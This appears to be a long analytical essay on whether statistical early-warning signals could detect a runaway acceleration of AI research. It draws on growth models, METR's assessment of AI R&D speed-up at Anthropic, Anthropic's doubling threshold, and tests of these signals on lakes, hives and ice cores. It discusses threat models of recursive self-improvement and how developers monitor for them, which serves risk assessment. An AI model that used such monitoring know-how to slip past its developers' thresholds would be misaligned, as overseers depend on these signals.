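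Eth and Davidson compared how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew, and concluded that r is probably above 1 once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues put λ/β at about 1, because software and research input each roughly tripled every year, so whether r exceeds 1 depends on f. By their estimate, r reaches 1 if one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests, makes research 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude over a period in which its models rose 16 points. That is about 9% per point, which implies an r of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but that the gain per point is growing. In a July note published by METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, two of them wrote that they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

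The main objection is that computing power may limit research. If labour and computing power count equally, so that R is the square root of their product, doubling AI labour multiplies R by only about 1.4. Even complete automation then gives f = 0.5, and r = 0.5 if λ/β is 1. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computation to test, extra AI researchers soon add nothing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well labour can replace computation, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments need. That helps, but some algorithms are useful only in very large training runs, so a company short of chips could have excellent methods it cannot use.

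### Growth that settles at the same speed

Below the threshold, growth stops changing when g = λn/(β − λf). Write g as this steady value plus a small disturbance y, and the equation becomes

dy/dt = −λn·y − (β − λf)y²

For small disturbances the last term hardly matters, so the recovery rate is λn and does not depend on the feedback f. The numbers below assume λn = 0.5 a year.

| β − λf | Steady growth rate a year | Time for software to double | Recovery rate a year |
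|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 17 months | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 months | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 7 weeks | 0.5 |

Stronger feedback weakens the brake, but the brake acts on faster growth, and the two effects cancel exactly. As feedback approaches the threshold, the steady state goes to infinity without ever meeting an unstable state, so there is no fold. If feedback weakened again, growth would return to its old level without hysteresis, though the software would stay improved.

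Yearly measurements of growth would have a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.61 in every row. If random shocks are proportional to growth, the variance rises a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, but only because growth is ten times larger, and the variance of its logarithm stays the same. Worse, the recovery rate depends on n. A chip shortage that halved the growth of other research inputs would also halve the recovery rate, and an analyst would see textbook signs of an approaching tipping point even though r had not changed.

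In this model, growth itself is a warning sign, but a late one. Suppose growth has settled at 0.5 and feedback then strengthens overnight, to just below the threshold in one case and just above it in the other.

| Years after the change | Growth rate if β − λf = 0.1 | Growth rate if β − λf = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 3.44 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 10.2 |

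One path levels off at 5, and the other goes to infinity before the end of the fifth year. After one year they differ by 14%, which is probably too small a difference to measure.

Growth can also speed up and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves only some of the methods that matter. If two processes each use half the computation and AI speeds up only one of them, total computation can fall by at most half, however much AI improves that process.

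### Why a reactor gives better warning

Nuclear fission, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to self-improvement, behaves differently. If a steady source adds S neutrons per generation to a reactor in which each neutron produces k new ones on average, and k is below 1, the population settles at S + kS + k²S + …, or S/(1 − k). That is 10 times the source at k = 0.9 and 100 times at k = 0.99. Getting most of the way there takes about 1/(1 − k) generations, so the population settles more slowly as k nears 1. Operators use this when they load fuel or withdraw control rods in steps. They wait for the neutron count to settle, plot its inverse and extend the line to zero, which is where the reactor will become critical.

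Steady growth in the research model has the same form, λn/β multiplied by 1/(1 − r). Its inverse also falls to zero in a straight line as f rises, so a developer could in principle make the operators' plot. But the operators change one thing at a time and wait for the system to settle. At a recovery rate of 0.5 a year, growth takes two years to cover 63% of the distance to a nearby steady level, and no company keeps its tools unchanged for that long.

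The research model lacks the reactor's slowing because it assumes that better software helps research at once. In practice, researchers work with a model that their company finished some months ago. Ord calls the time around this loop the generation time, a term that nuclear physicists also use, and shows that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. The delay matters for warning as well. If software from a time T ago sets today's research input, steady growth g* stays the same, but the recovery rate q now satisfies

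q = g*(β − λf·exp(qT))

With β = 1 and a delay of half a year, the recovery rates for the three rows of the first table are 0.5, 0.39 and 0.15, and the rate falls to 0.02 at β − λf = 0.01. So critical slowing down returns, even though there is no fold. When growth is fast, nearly all new research input comes from the previous round of software. A fraction close to r of any disturbance then carries over from each round to the next, just as a fraction k carries over between generations of neutrons.

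This is the best case for statistical early warning of a research explosion, but AI that speeds up research would presumably also shorten the loop, which would hide part of the slowing. In the third row, cutting the delay from six months to about five weeks raises the recovery rate from 0.15 to 0.34.

A response in simple proportion to growth adds to f and produces no fold. A real fold needs a response that is weak at first, then steep, then saturated. Funding might respond this way. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which better AI earns more, and the earnings pay for more chips. Suppose fast progress adds s·g²/(c² + g²) to λn, where s is the largest possible addition and c is the growth rate at which half of it has arrived. The algebra then allows two stable growth rates only if s is more than eight times λn. With fourth powers in place of squares, which make the response more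 abrupt, s needs to be only 1.8 times λn. When there are two stable rates, recovery slows to a stop before the jump, and growth can stay high after conditions return to what they were. Nobody seems to know whether investors respond that sharply.

### The speed-up inside the companies

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessment drew on eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from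 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the missing parts. This omission matters because bottlenecks determine f.

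The equation allows a rough test, because g′/g is always less than λn below the threshold. The midpoints of METR's two periods are about 1.3 years apart, so a 1.9-fold rise in the growth rate means g′/g was about 0.5 a year, and the range from 1.1 to 2.9 gives 0.07 to 0.8. If research input was tripling every year without AI's help, n was about 1.1, and if λ is 0.5, λn was about 0.55. The central estimate of g′/g is therefore just below λn.

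Capability also depends on training computation, not just software. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that software progress must have sped up 2.5 to 3 times for overall progress to have doubled. That raises the figure to between 0.7 and 0.85 and puts Anthropic past the threshold unless λ is above about 0.65. The result is fragile because n has probably changed. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computation going to coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, and such an increase speeds up growth whether or not r is near 1.

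Keeping up a faster pace is also harder than reaching it. Growth holds steady only if λ times the growth of research input equals β·g. With λ/β = 1, software that triples every year needs research input that triples every year. Doubling that pace, to a ninefold gain a year, requires research input to grow ninefold a year. If people and chips still supply only a threefold rise, AI's contribution also has to triple every year. Cotra makes the same point and estimates that Anthropic needs about a tenfold gain in researchers' output today, close to the 12-fold gain its staff informally report. Such reports are probably too high. Kwa (2026), also at METR, inferred from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, and colleagues at METR disagree even with that estimate.

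Tests of individual tasks show that AI's help with research is uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that agents completed, without help, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that people were in charge of setting priorities and judging which results to pursue.

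Inventing methods may be even harder. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that agents will make concrete gains that benchmarks can measure but remain weaker at major breakthroughs. Even measurable gains can be hard to find. METR set agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts have spent years optimising. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the agents were cost-effective only up to budgets in the low thousands of dollars, compared with about $250,000 of human effort, though METR tested only older models. These results fit a growth spurt better than a runaway loop, but they reflect r only at the time of testing, and it could be rising fast.

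### A line at twice the speed

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the rate of progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. According to Cotra, the doubling can be either observed or expected, as long as Anthropic can plausibly attribute it to AI. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra went further, taking METR's assessment of the speed-up as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed the doubling threshold.

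In the research model, the settled growth rate doubles when r reaches 0.5. If software has to speed up 2.5 to 3 times, r must reach between 0.6 and 0.67. Either threshold is well below r = 1, which leaves a safety margin. But growth takes time to respond to stronger feedback. In the example with two paths, the growth rate passes double its old value after 1.6 years on the path that levels off and after 1.2 years on the one that runs away. A company that waited to observe a doubling could find r already above 1. Counting an expected speed-up is therefore more cautious, though the date of crossing then depends on the company's own forecast.

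## Is the record of AI progress long and slow enough to test?

Applying Anthropic's doubling threshold requires only an estimate of how fast models are improving. Early-warning statistics require much more, starting with a stable state, which AI capability shows little sign of having. Even if AI progress were a single system with a restoring force, an analyst would still need a record long enough to measure small fluctuations, from a period in which conditions changed slowly enough for the system to keep up.

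### From a record to a warning

In a workable example from climate science, *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008) used records from ice cores and ocean sediments to examine eight abrupt shifts, from the appearance of polar ice caps 34 million years ago to the drying of North Africa about 5,000 years ago. Its procedure, with small variations, is the usual one.

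1. Cut the record off before the shift. Points from the shift itself resemble one another closely and would create a false signal. Then space the remaining points evenly by drawing straight lines between measurements.
2. Remove the trend. Dakos and colleagues averaged neighbouring points to get a smooth line and subtracted it. The residuals, which are what remains, are the fluctuations that carry the signal.
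3. Slide a window along the residuals, one point at a time. Their window was half as long as the record.
4. Compute the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation inside each window. Dakos and colleagues used autocorrelation.
5. Test for a rise. Kendall's τ (tau) compares every pair of windows. It is 1 if the later window always has the higher value and −1 if it always has the lower one.

A high τ is not enough to show that a system is losing stability, because values from windows that overlap almost completely can drift up or down together by chance. Dakos and colleagues therefore made 1,000 artificial series for each record, with the same length and similar statistical properties but no loss of stability, and counted how many scored at least as high. This check doesn't rule out every kind of false alarm. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) shows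 that τ can come close to 1 when only the outside noise gets stronger.

Autocorrelation rose before all eight climate shifts, but only the three longest records, with 482, 591 and 2,652 points, showed a rise that the artificial series rarely matched. Dakos and colleagues concede that about half of the rises could be due to chance, although it is very unlikely that all eight are. The North African record had 40 points almost a century apart, and its estimated autocorrelation was mostly negative.

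### How many points are enough

An autocorrelation estimated from n points has a standard error, the typical size of its sampling error, of about

√((1 − a²)/n)

where a is the true value. Suppose that autocorrelation rises from 0.5 in an early window to 0.8 in a later one, which would mean that recovery had become about three times slower. With 10 points in each window, the two standard errors are 0.27 and 0.19. They combine to √(0.27² + 0.19²), or 0.33, so the error is larger than the rise of 0.3 that the analyst wants to see.

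The last column below gives the chance that a test which raises a false alarm 5% of the time would detect this rise.

| Points in each window | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.43 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.29 | 27% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 89% |

The formula makes short windows look more reliable than they are. Estimating the average from the same few points biases the estimated autocorrelation downwards by roughly (1 + 3a)/n, where a is the true autocorrelation and n is the number of points. With 10 points, a true value of 0.8 is estimated on average at about 0.46 and a true value of 0.5 at about 0.25, so the difference between them shrinks by nearly a third.

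Variance is only a slightly better indicator. It should triple in this example, but when successive points are so alike, its standard error in a window of 10 is nearly as large as the variance itself.

Even the good climate records are not much longer than the minimum needed for this kind of test. Before the end of the last ice age, autocorrelation rose from roughly 0.66 to 0.78. With about 295 points in each half of the record, that rise is about twice its standard error. Masuda's simulations require a similar amount of data. The method starts only when it has 100 observations at each of eight settings of the control parameter, or 800 in total, and the simulations use up to 50 settings.

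Measuring more often would help only up to a point. When observations are close together, a is about 1 − λΔt, where λ is again the recovery rate and Δt is the time between observations. The standard error of a is then about √(2λΔt/n). Dividing by Δt gives the standard error of the recovery rate, √(2λ/T), where T = nΔt is the length of the window. For a given recovery rate, this error depends only on the length of the window, not on the number of observations in it. Measuring the recovery rate to within 20% takes a window about 50 recovery times long.

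In the previous section's research model, growth recovers at a rate of 0.5 a year, so one recovery time is two years and the window would have to last a century. If AI progress recovered within a month, a window of about four years would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research input triples every year, so it would grow 81-fold over those four years, while the method assumes that conditions stay nearly constant.

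### When conditions change too fast

In the fold equation, the stable state √μ moves down at a speed of ε/(2√μ) when μ falls at a rate ε (epsilon). The system follows it at the recovery rate 2√μ, so it trails behind by the first quantity divided by the second:

lag = ε/(4μ)

As μ shrinks, the lag grows and √μ falls. At μ = ε^(2/3), the limit given in the first section, the lag is already a quarter of √μ, and tracking soon fails. For ε = 0.01, this limit is μ ≈ 0.05.

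Faster change cuts off the part of the approach to the tipping point where the signal is strongest and leaves fewer observations of the rest. The next table compares the average autocorrelation in the first and second halves of the usable record, with μ starting at 1 and one observation per unit of time.

| Rate ε | μ where tracking fails | Usable observations | Rise in autocorrelation | Standard error of the rise |
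|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 990 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 95 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 8 | 0.12 | 0.70 |

The warning is clear at a speed of ε = 0.001. At ε = 0.01 the rise is no larger than its error, and at ε = 0.1 there is no warning.

Climate scientists also face this problem. Dakos and colleagues note that carbon dioxide is rising fast compared with the response of ice caps and ocean heat, so slowing down may not show within a century. According to the press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, human influence is "simply too fast" to generate records long enough for the method. The researchers are more hopeful about parts of the climate that change faster, such as regional wind patterns.

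*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) lists four requirements for a useful warning. The first is that the forcing is slow compared with the system. The others are small noise, a reliable estimate of stability and a trend that will continue. To extrapolate the trend, analysts can use the square of the recovery rate, which equals 4μ. If μ falls steadily, the square falls in a straight line, and extending that line to zero gives a date for the fold. Reactor operators extend their plot of inverse neutron counts in a similar way. Ashwin and colleagues warn that even a very good fit over a long period does not guarantee that the line will reach zero.

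Researchers also study chains in which a slow system drives a faster one. If the slow system tips, the forcing on the fast one suddenly becomes much quicker, and any warning lasts only about as long as the slow system takes to tip. If society is the system that tips, as in the view described earlier, then rising AI capability is the forcing. A sudden acceleration in AI research could therefore shorten the warning available from hospital or school records, even if those records had been adequate until then.

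### Three records

The best-known record of AI progress is METR's time horizon series. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as how long human experts take on tasks that an AI agent should complete half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times, and a fitted curve relates its success rate to the logarithm of the time humans take.

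*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a more recent doubling time of about four months. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 26 AI systems, enough for two separate windows of 13.

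The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons is more robust than the estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of four months, a shift of that size equals nearly five months of progress. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%.

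The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, has grown almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before. Only models that set a new record count towards this trend, so even a new record every month would supply just 48 data points in four years. Measurement error is also considerable. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) reads a trend of 29 points a year from METR's graph of Anthropic's scores on a similar index. At that pace, the Gemini interval covers almost three months of progress.

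The newest public record is of pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reported it in November. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models. With natural logarithms, these values mean that the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then above 45%.

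Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by METR, plotted 13 OpenAI models. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. The scatter is large compared with the earlier trend. From 2022 to the break, the fitted line fell by roughly 0.08, about as much as the loss fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

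| Record | Points | Trend | Scatter or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | 26 AI systems | Doubling every seven months, more recently every four | Up to 2.3-fold from errors in human times |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | At most 48, with a record every month | Growth almost twice as fast since April 2024 | About 7 points across one model's interval |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 13 models | Down 0.022 a year, then 0.156 | A step of 0.08 between two models |

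The loss record has 13 points, so each half has about six, which gives a 17% chance of detecting the example rise. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) added a second series, Anthropic's loss curve, on 4 December. But the two companies' losses depend on different training data and different ways of splitting text into tokens, so an analyst cannot simply join them into a longer record.

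### What the scatter is made of

More data points would not settle what causes their scatter. Early-warning theory needs fluctuations caused by disturbances to the system, but most of the scatter in these records has other causes.

The selection of models can also change the variance. Companies choose which models to release, and METR tests some of those. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it left out some models that had been far from the best of their time. This makes sense for estimating a trend, but it removes downward fluctuations. If the noise followed a bell curve and every model below the trend were left out, the remaining scatter would have only 36% of the true variance. If a company then became less selective about its releases, the measured variance would rise even if stability had not changed.

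Saturated tests also distort the scatter in scores. On a test of 100 questions, luck alone varies the score by about 5 points for a model that gets half of them right, and by about 2 points for one that gets 95%. This drop in variance near a perfect score could hide a real warning.

METR's tasks can produce the opposite error. Before the January update, the set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so METR measured the newest models least precisely. Larger measurement error at the end of a record looks like rising variance. The update raised the number of long tasks to 31 and made the estimates more precise, which an analyst might have mistaken for returning stability. METR changed its task set again in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a set that includes far longer and more open-ended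 tasks.

The scale itself can affect how widely horizons scatter. Fithian finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so a model that improves slightly can jump across this range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons would therefore scatter widely while models were in that range and less widely once they had left it.

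Models also differ in kind. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) points out that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers, and Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not reflect this stage. The effect is not confined to one company. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) finds that open-weight reasoning models with the same loss still gain on the Epoch index about half as fast (52%) as the best open-weight models do. If o3 lies far above a line through earlier models, the reason is that OpenAI built a different sort of model, not that something disturbed the system.

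When a record mixes developers, its autocorrelation depends on the order in which they release models. If one company's models always score 3 points above the trend and another's 3 points below, the lag-1 autocorrelation is −1 when they take turns and strongly positive when each releases several in a row. Using only one company's models only partly solves this, because the trend can still depend on which models are included. When dprkay replotted Anthropic's scores using only the largest models, only the public ones and only the Opus line, the slopes differed.

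Uneven release dates create another false signal. Filling a gap with a value halfway between its neighbours makes successive points artificially alike. Doing this between each consecutive pair of independent scores raises the autocorrelation from 0 to about 0.67. Dakos and colleagues checked that their results held without the filled-in points, which is possible with hundreds of measurements but hardly with 13.

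### Why a bend is not a warning

Analysts of AI progress mostly look for a change of slope. They fit the whole record with one straight line and then with two lines that meet at a break, and check whether the second fit is enough better to justify its extra parameters. Epoch AI made this kind of comparison on four measures and found a bend in three. A single line best fit the fourth, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

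Such a test examines the trend, but critical slowing down appears in the fluctuations around the trend. The second step of the early-warning procedure therefore removes the trend, including any bend. A record can bend sharply while the system's recovery rate stays constant, as growth does in the research model when feedback strengthens. A system can also approach a fold for a long time with hardly any visible bend in its record.

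Removing the trend badly makes a bend in the data look like autocorrelation. For example, 13 evenly spaced scores might have no noise, with the first nine identical and the last four falling by one unit each time. Subtracting the best-fitting straight line leaves residuals that run below zero, then above it, then below it again, with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.65. An analyst who subtracted a straight line from OpenAI's loss record could report strong autocorrelation that came entirely from the bend.

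Someone who believes in a fold might still take the bend as indirect evidence of one, but 13 data points cannot test the rise in variance that a fold would imply. In the fold model of capability, progress steepens in proportion to 1/λ as the fold approaches, where λ is the recovery rate. If investment had kept growing at the same speed, a sevenfold steeper trend would mean a recovery rate seven times lower and a variance seven times higher. But because successive models are so alike, the expected error in the variance ratio is as large as the rise itself.

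The date of the acceleration also depends on the measure. Epoch AI dates it to April 2024 in its own index and October 2024 in METR's horizons. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time and turned downward in February 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use several output tokens.

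There are also more ordinary explanations for the bend in the loss. Mowshowitz relays Ord's concern that it is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test dataset is small. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Catching up in this way would make the loss fall steeply without any system becoming less stable.

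## What the signals have shown in systems that may really tip

Public records of AI progress are too short to test, but ecologists and climate scientists have tried the same statistics on lakes, insects and ice cores, where a stable state is more plausible. Their successes and failures show how much an analyst could conclude from a signal in AI data, or from its absence.

### An experiment on two lakes

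The best-known success comes from two small neighbouring lakes in the Upper Peninsula of Michigan. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues gradually added top predators to one, Peter Lake, over three years and monitored the other as a reference (*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, 2011). Seekell (2023), a member of the team, describes measurements throughout the food web. The researchers had reason to expect a tipping point because adult predatory fish eat the fish that compete with their young, so more adults mean more surviving young, and later more adults. The signals appeared in Peter Lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

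That timing is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared. A manager would have learned of a change in progress. The experiment also had only one lake of each kind, so some of the difference between them may have been due to chance. Carpenter concedes in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that such intense, continuous monitoring may not be practical everywhere.

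Laboratory work gives cleaner evidence. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews experiments in which yeast and cyanobacteria recovered more slowly as researchers pushed them towards collapse. In both cases the researchers had good grounds for expecting a fold, and they could repeat the experiment.

The signals perform much worse on records that nobody collected to test them. In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016) tested both signals on 126 datasets of long-term counts, covering 55 kinds of marine and freshwater organisms. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the outcome in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*.

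| Outcome | Variance (170 tests) | Autocorrelation (152 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, and numbers changed nonlinearly | 16 (9%) | 19 (13%) |
| Signal, but no such change | 53% | 47% |
| Change, but no signal | 38% | 40% |

Each column adds up to 100%, so the totals apparently leave out the cases with neither a signal nor a change. If so, about 106 tests showed rising variance, and only 15% of those signals were right. Rising variance detected about 20% of the roughly 80 changes. For autocorrelation, 21% of the signals were right, and they detected 24% of the changes. Without the omitted cases, nobody can tell from these numbers whether the signals were better than guessing.

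The signals may have performed poorly partly because some of the changes they were tested on were not critical transitions. An animal population can change nonlinearly for many reasons, most of which don't involve a fold bifurcation. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023), a study of plankton in lakes around the world, found few critical transitions to predict. But someone monitoring a system of unknown structure can't tell beforehand whether the signals are suited to it.

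### Ten hives

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, because their records included honey bee colonies that survived as well as ones that collapsed. The records came from a 2018 experiment in northern Italy, in which beekeepers left five colonies untreated against a parasitic mite and treated five others 4 km away. Four of the untreated colonies collapsed, and all the treated ones survived.

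A sensor in the middle of each hive recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November. Bees keep the hive near 35°C in summer, so a weakening colony might control its temperature less well. Proverbio and colleagues followed much the same procedure as Dakos and colleagues, but used only the data available up to each date.

They scored each signal by a standard measure, AUC, which is the area under a curve that plots correct warnings against false alarms. It is roughly the chance that the signal ranks a collapsing colony above a surviving one, so a perfect signal scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

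| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The signals rose in hives that collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they often rose in healthy hives too. With four collapses and six survivors, chance alone would typically move an AUC by about 0.2, so the experiment does not show that average temperature is the better guide. A very reliable signal would probably have stood out even among ten hives.

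Proverbio and colleagues also simulated a colony whose foragers died at ten different rates, from safe to nearly fatal. Variance and autocorrelation rose significantly only when the simulation ran for about 1,600 days at each rate, or about 44 years in all. With one year at each rate, no lasting signal appeared. Real hives posed further problems. In some, the temperature stayed steady while the number of bees fell, and the outside disturbances were correlated over time, although the theory assumes they are independent.

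### The same readings from a gentle decline

Kéfi and colleagues found signals before smooth, reversible changes that can be identical to those before a fold. Their grazing equation shows this when K = 2, where there is no fold. With no grazing, the plants recover from a small disturbance at a rate of 1. As grazing increases to c = 1, the rate falls to 0.5, the variance doubles and the lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.61.

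As μ falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, the fold equation gives exactly the same readings as the plants, so an analyst with perfect measurements over that range could not use the signals to tell the two apart. If conditions keep getting worse, the plants start to recover from disturbances faster again and dwindle gradually, while the system with the fold tips at μ = 0.

Kéfi and colleagues found the same rise before a population dwindles to extinction and before a steady population starts to cycle. They suggest also looking at the level, which usually changes little before a fold but visibly falls as a population heads to extinction.

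### Sudden shifts without slowing down

The reverse also happens. Boettiger and colleagues sorted the known cases by whether the shift was sudden and whether recovery slowed beforehand.

| Type of change | Recovery slows first | Recovery does not slow |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yeast, cyanobacteria, Peter Lake | Some chaotic populations, large outside shocks, jumps caused by chance |
| Gradual or reversible | Smooth decline under grazing, water fleas slowly starved to extinction | Most ordinary change |

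In one model of a population that fluctuates chaotically even without outside disturbance, the variance falls as predation nears the level that wipes the population out. In another such model, with three species spread over six patches of habitat, a slight increase in environmental randomness kills off the top predator without a prior rise in variance.

Looking at the wrong variable can also hide a real fold. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model with juveniles, adults and predators in which the signals appeared only in the number of juveniles, and only when the disturbances affected juveniles alone.

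The best-studied dispute over early-warning signals in a real system concerns Greenland's climate. During the last ice age, Greenland's temperature repeatedly rose by about 10°C within a couple of decades. In 2010, Ditlevsen and Johnsen examined ice-core records of 25 of these abrupt changes, found no sign of critical slowing down beforehand and concluded that random variation within the climate had triggered them.

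Rypdal (2015), in *Early-Warning Signals for the onsets of Greenland Interstadials*, disagreed in part. Slow natural variation might hide a loss of stability in faster processes, so Rypdal removed the slow part by subtracting a 100-year moving average. Across the cold periods longer than 300 years, the remaining fluctuations grew as a warming approached (p = 0.04). Rypdal also warned that if an average across events includes the sharp cooling at the start of each cold period, the fluctuations seem to grow even when they do not.

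Both sides inferred recovery from fluctuations. Lohmann (2025), in *Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, measured it directly, using volcanic eruptions as the disturbance. A large eruption cools the climate for a few years. The ice core holds traces of hundreds of eruptions, so Lohmann could average out their differences and compare the response early and late in each cold or warm period.

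Before the abrupt warmings, the response to eruptions stayed the same across the three stages of the cold periods in all eight records from the core, which included temperature, dust and sea salt. The average for each stage covered at least 160 eruptions. Before the abrupt coolings, three of the eight records showed a stronger response in the final stage, and the response seemed to last about two years longer.

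Variance, one of the usual warning statistics, rose in nearly every record before both warmings and coolings. Some of the rise before the warmings occurs because thicker yearly layers of snow preserve more of the original variation. Lohmann estimates that this effect alone could raise the variance by up to 8%. Dust showed the opposite pattern before the coolings, with a slower recovery but no rise in variance.

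Lohmann has little confidence that the warmings had any precursor, though earlier work suggests that they were partly predictable and so not pure chance. Conditions may have changed too fast for a precursor to appear, or an eruption may have set off a warming before the cold state had lost its stability. In either case, an observer measuring how quickly the climate recovered from disturbances would have had no warning of a 10°C rise.

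### Studying only the collapses

Many tests of early-warning signals start from systems known to have shifted. Dakos and colleagues did this with eight climate shifts, and Gsell (2016) did the same with five freshwater ecosystems, where some of the signals appeared but were ambiguous. Such studies can measure how often a signal comes before a shift, but not how often the same signal appears when no shift follows.

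Besides lacking comparisons, an analyst who collects only the records that end in a jump will tend to find rising variance and autocorrelation even in systems whose stability never changed. A run of kicks in the same direction can carry such a system over the rim by chance. Just before the jump, the system has wandered unusually far, and successive observations look unusually alike. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated systems that had shifted purely by chance and found this excess of false alarms.

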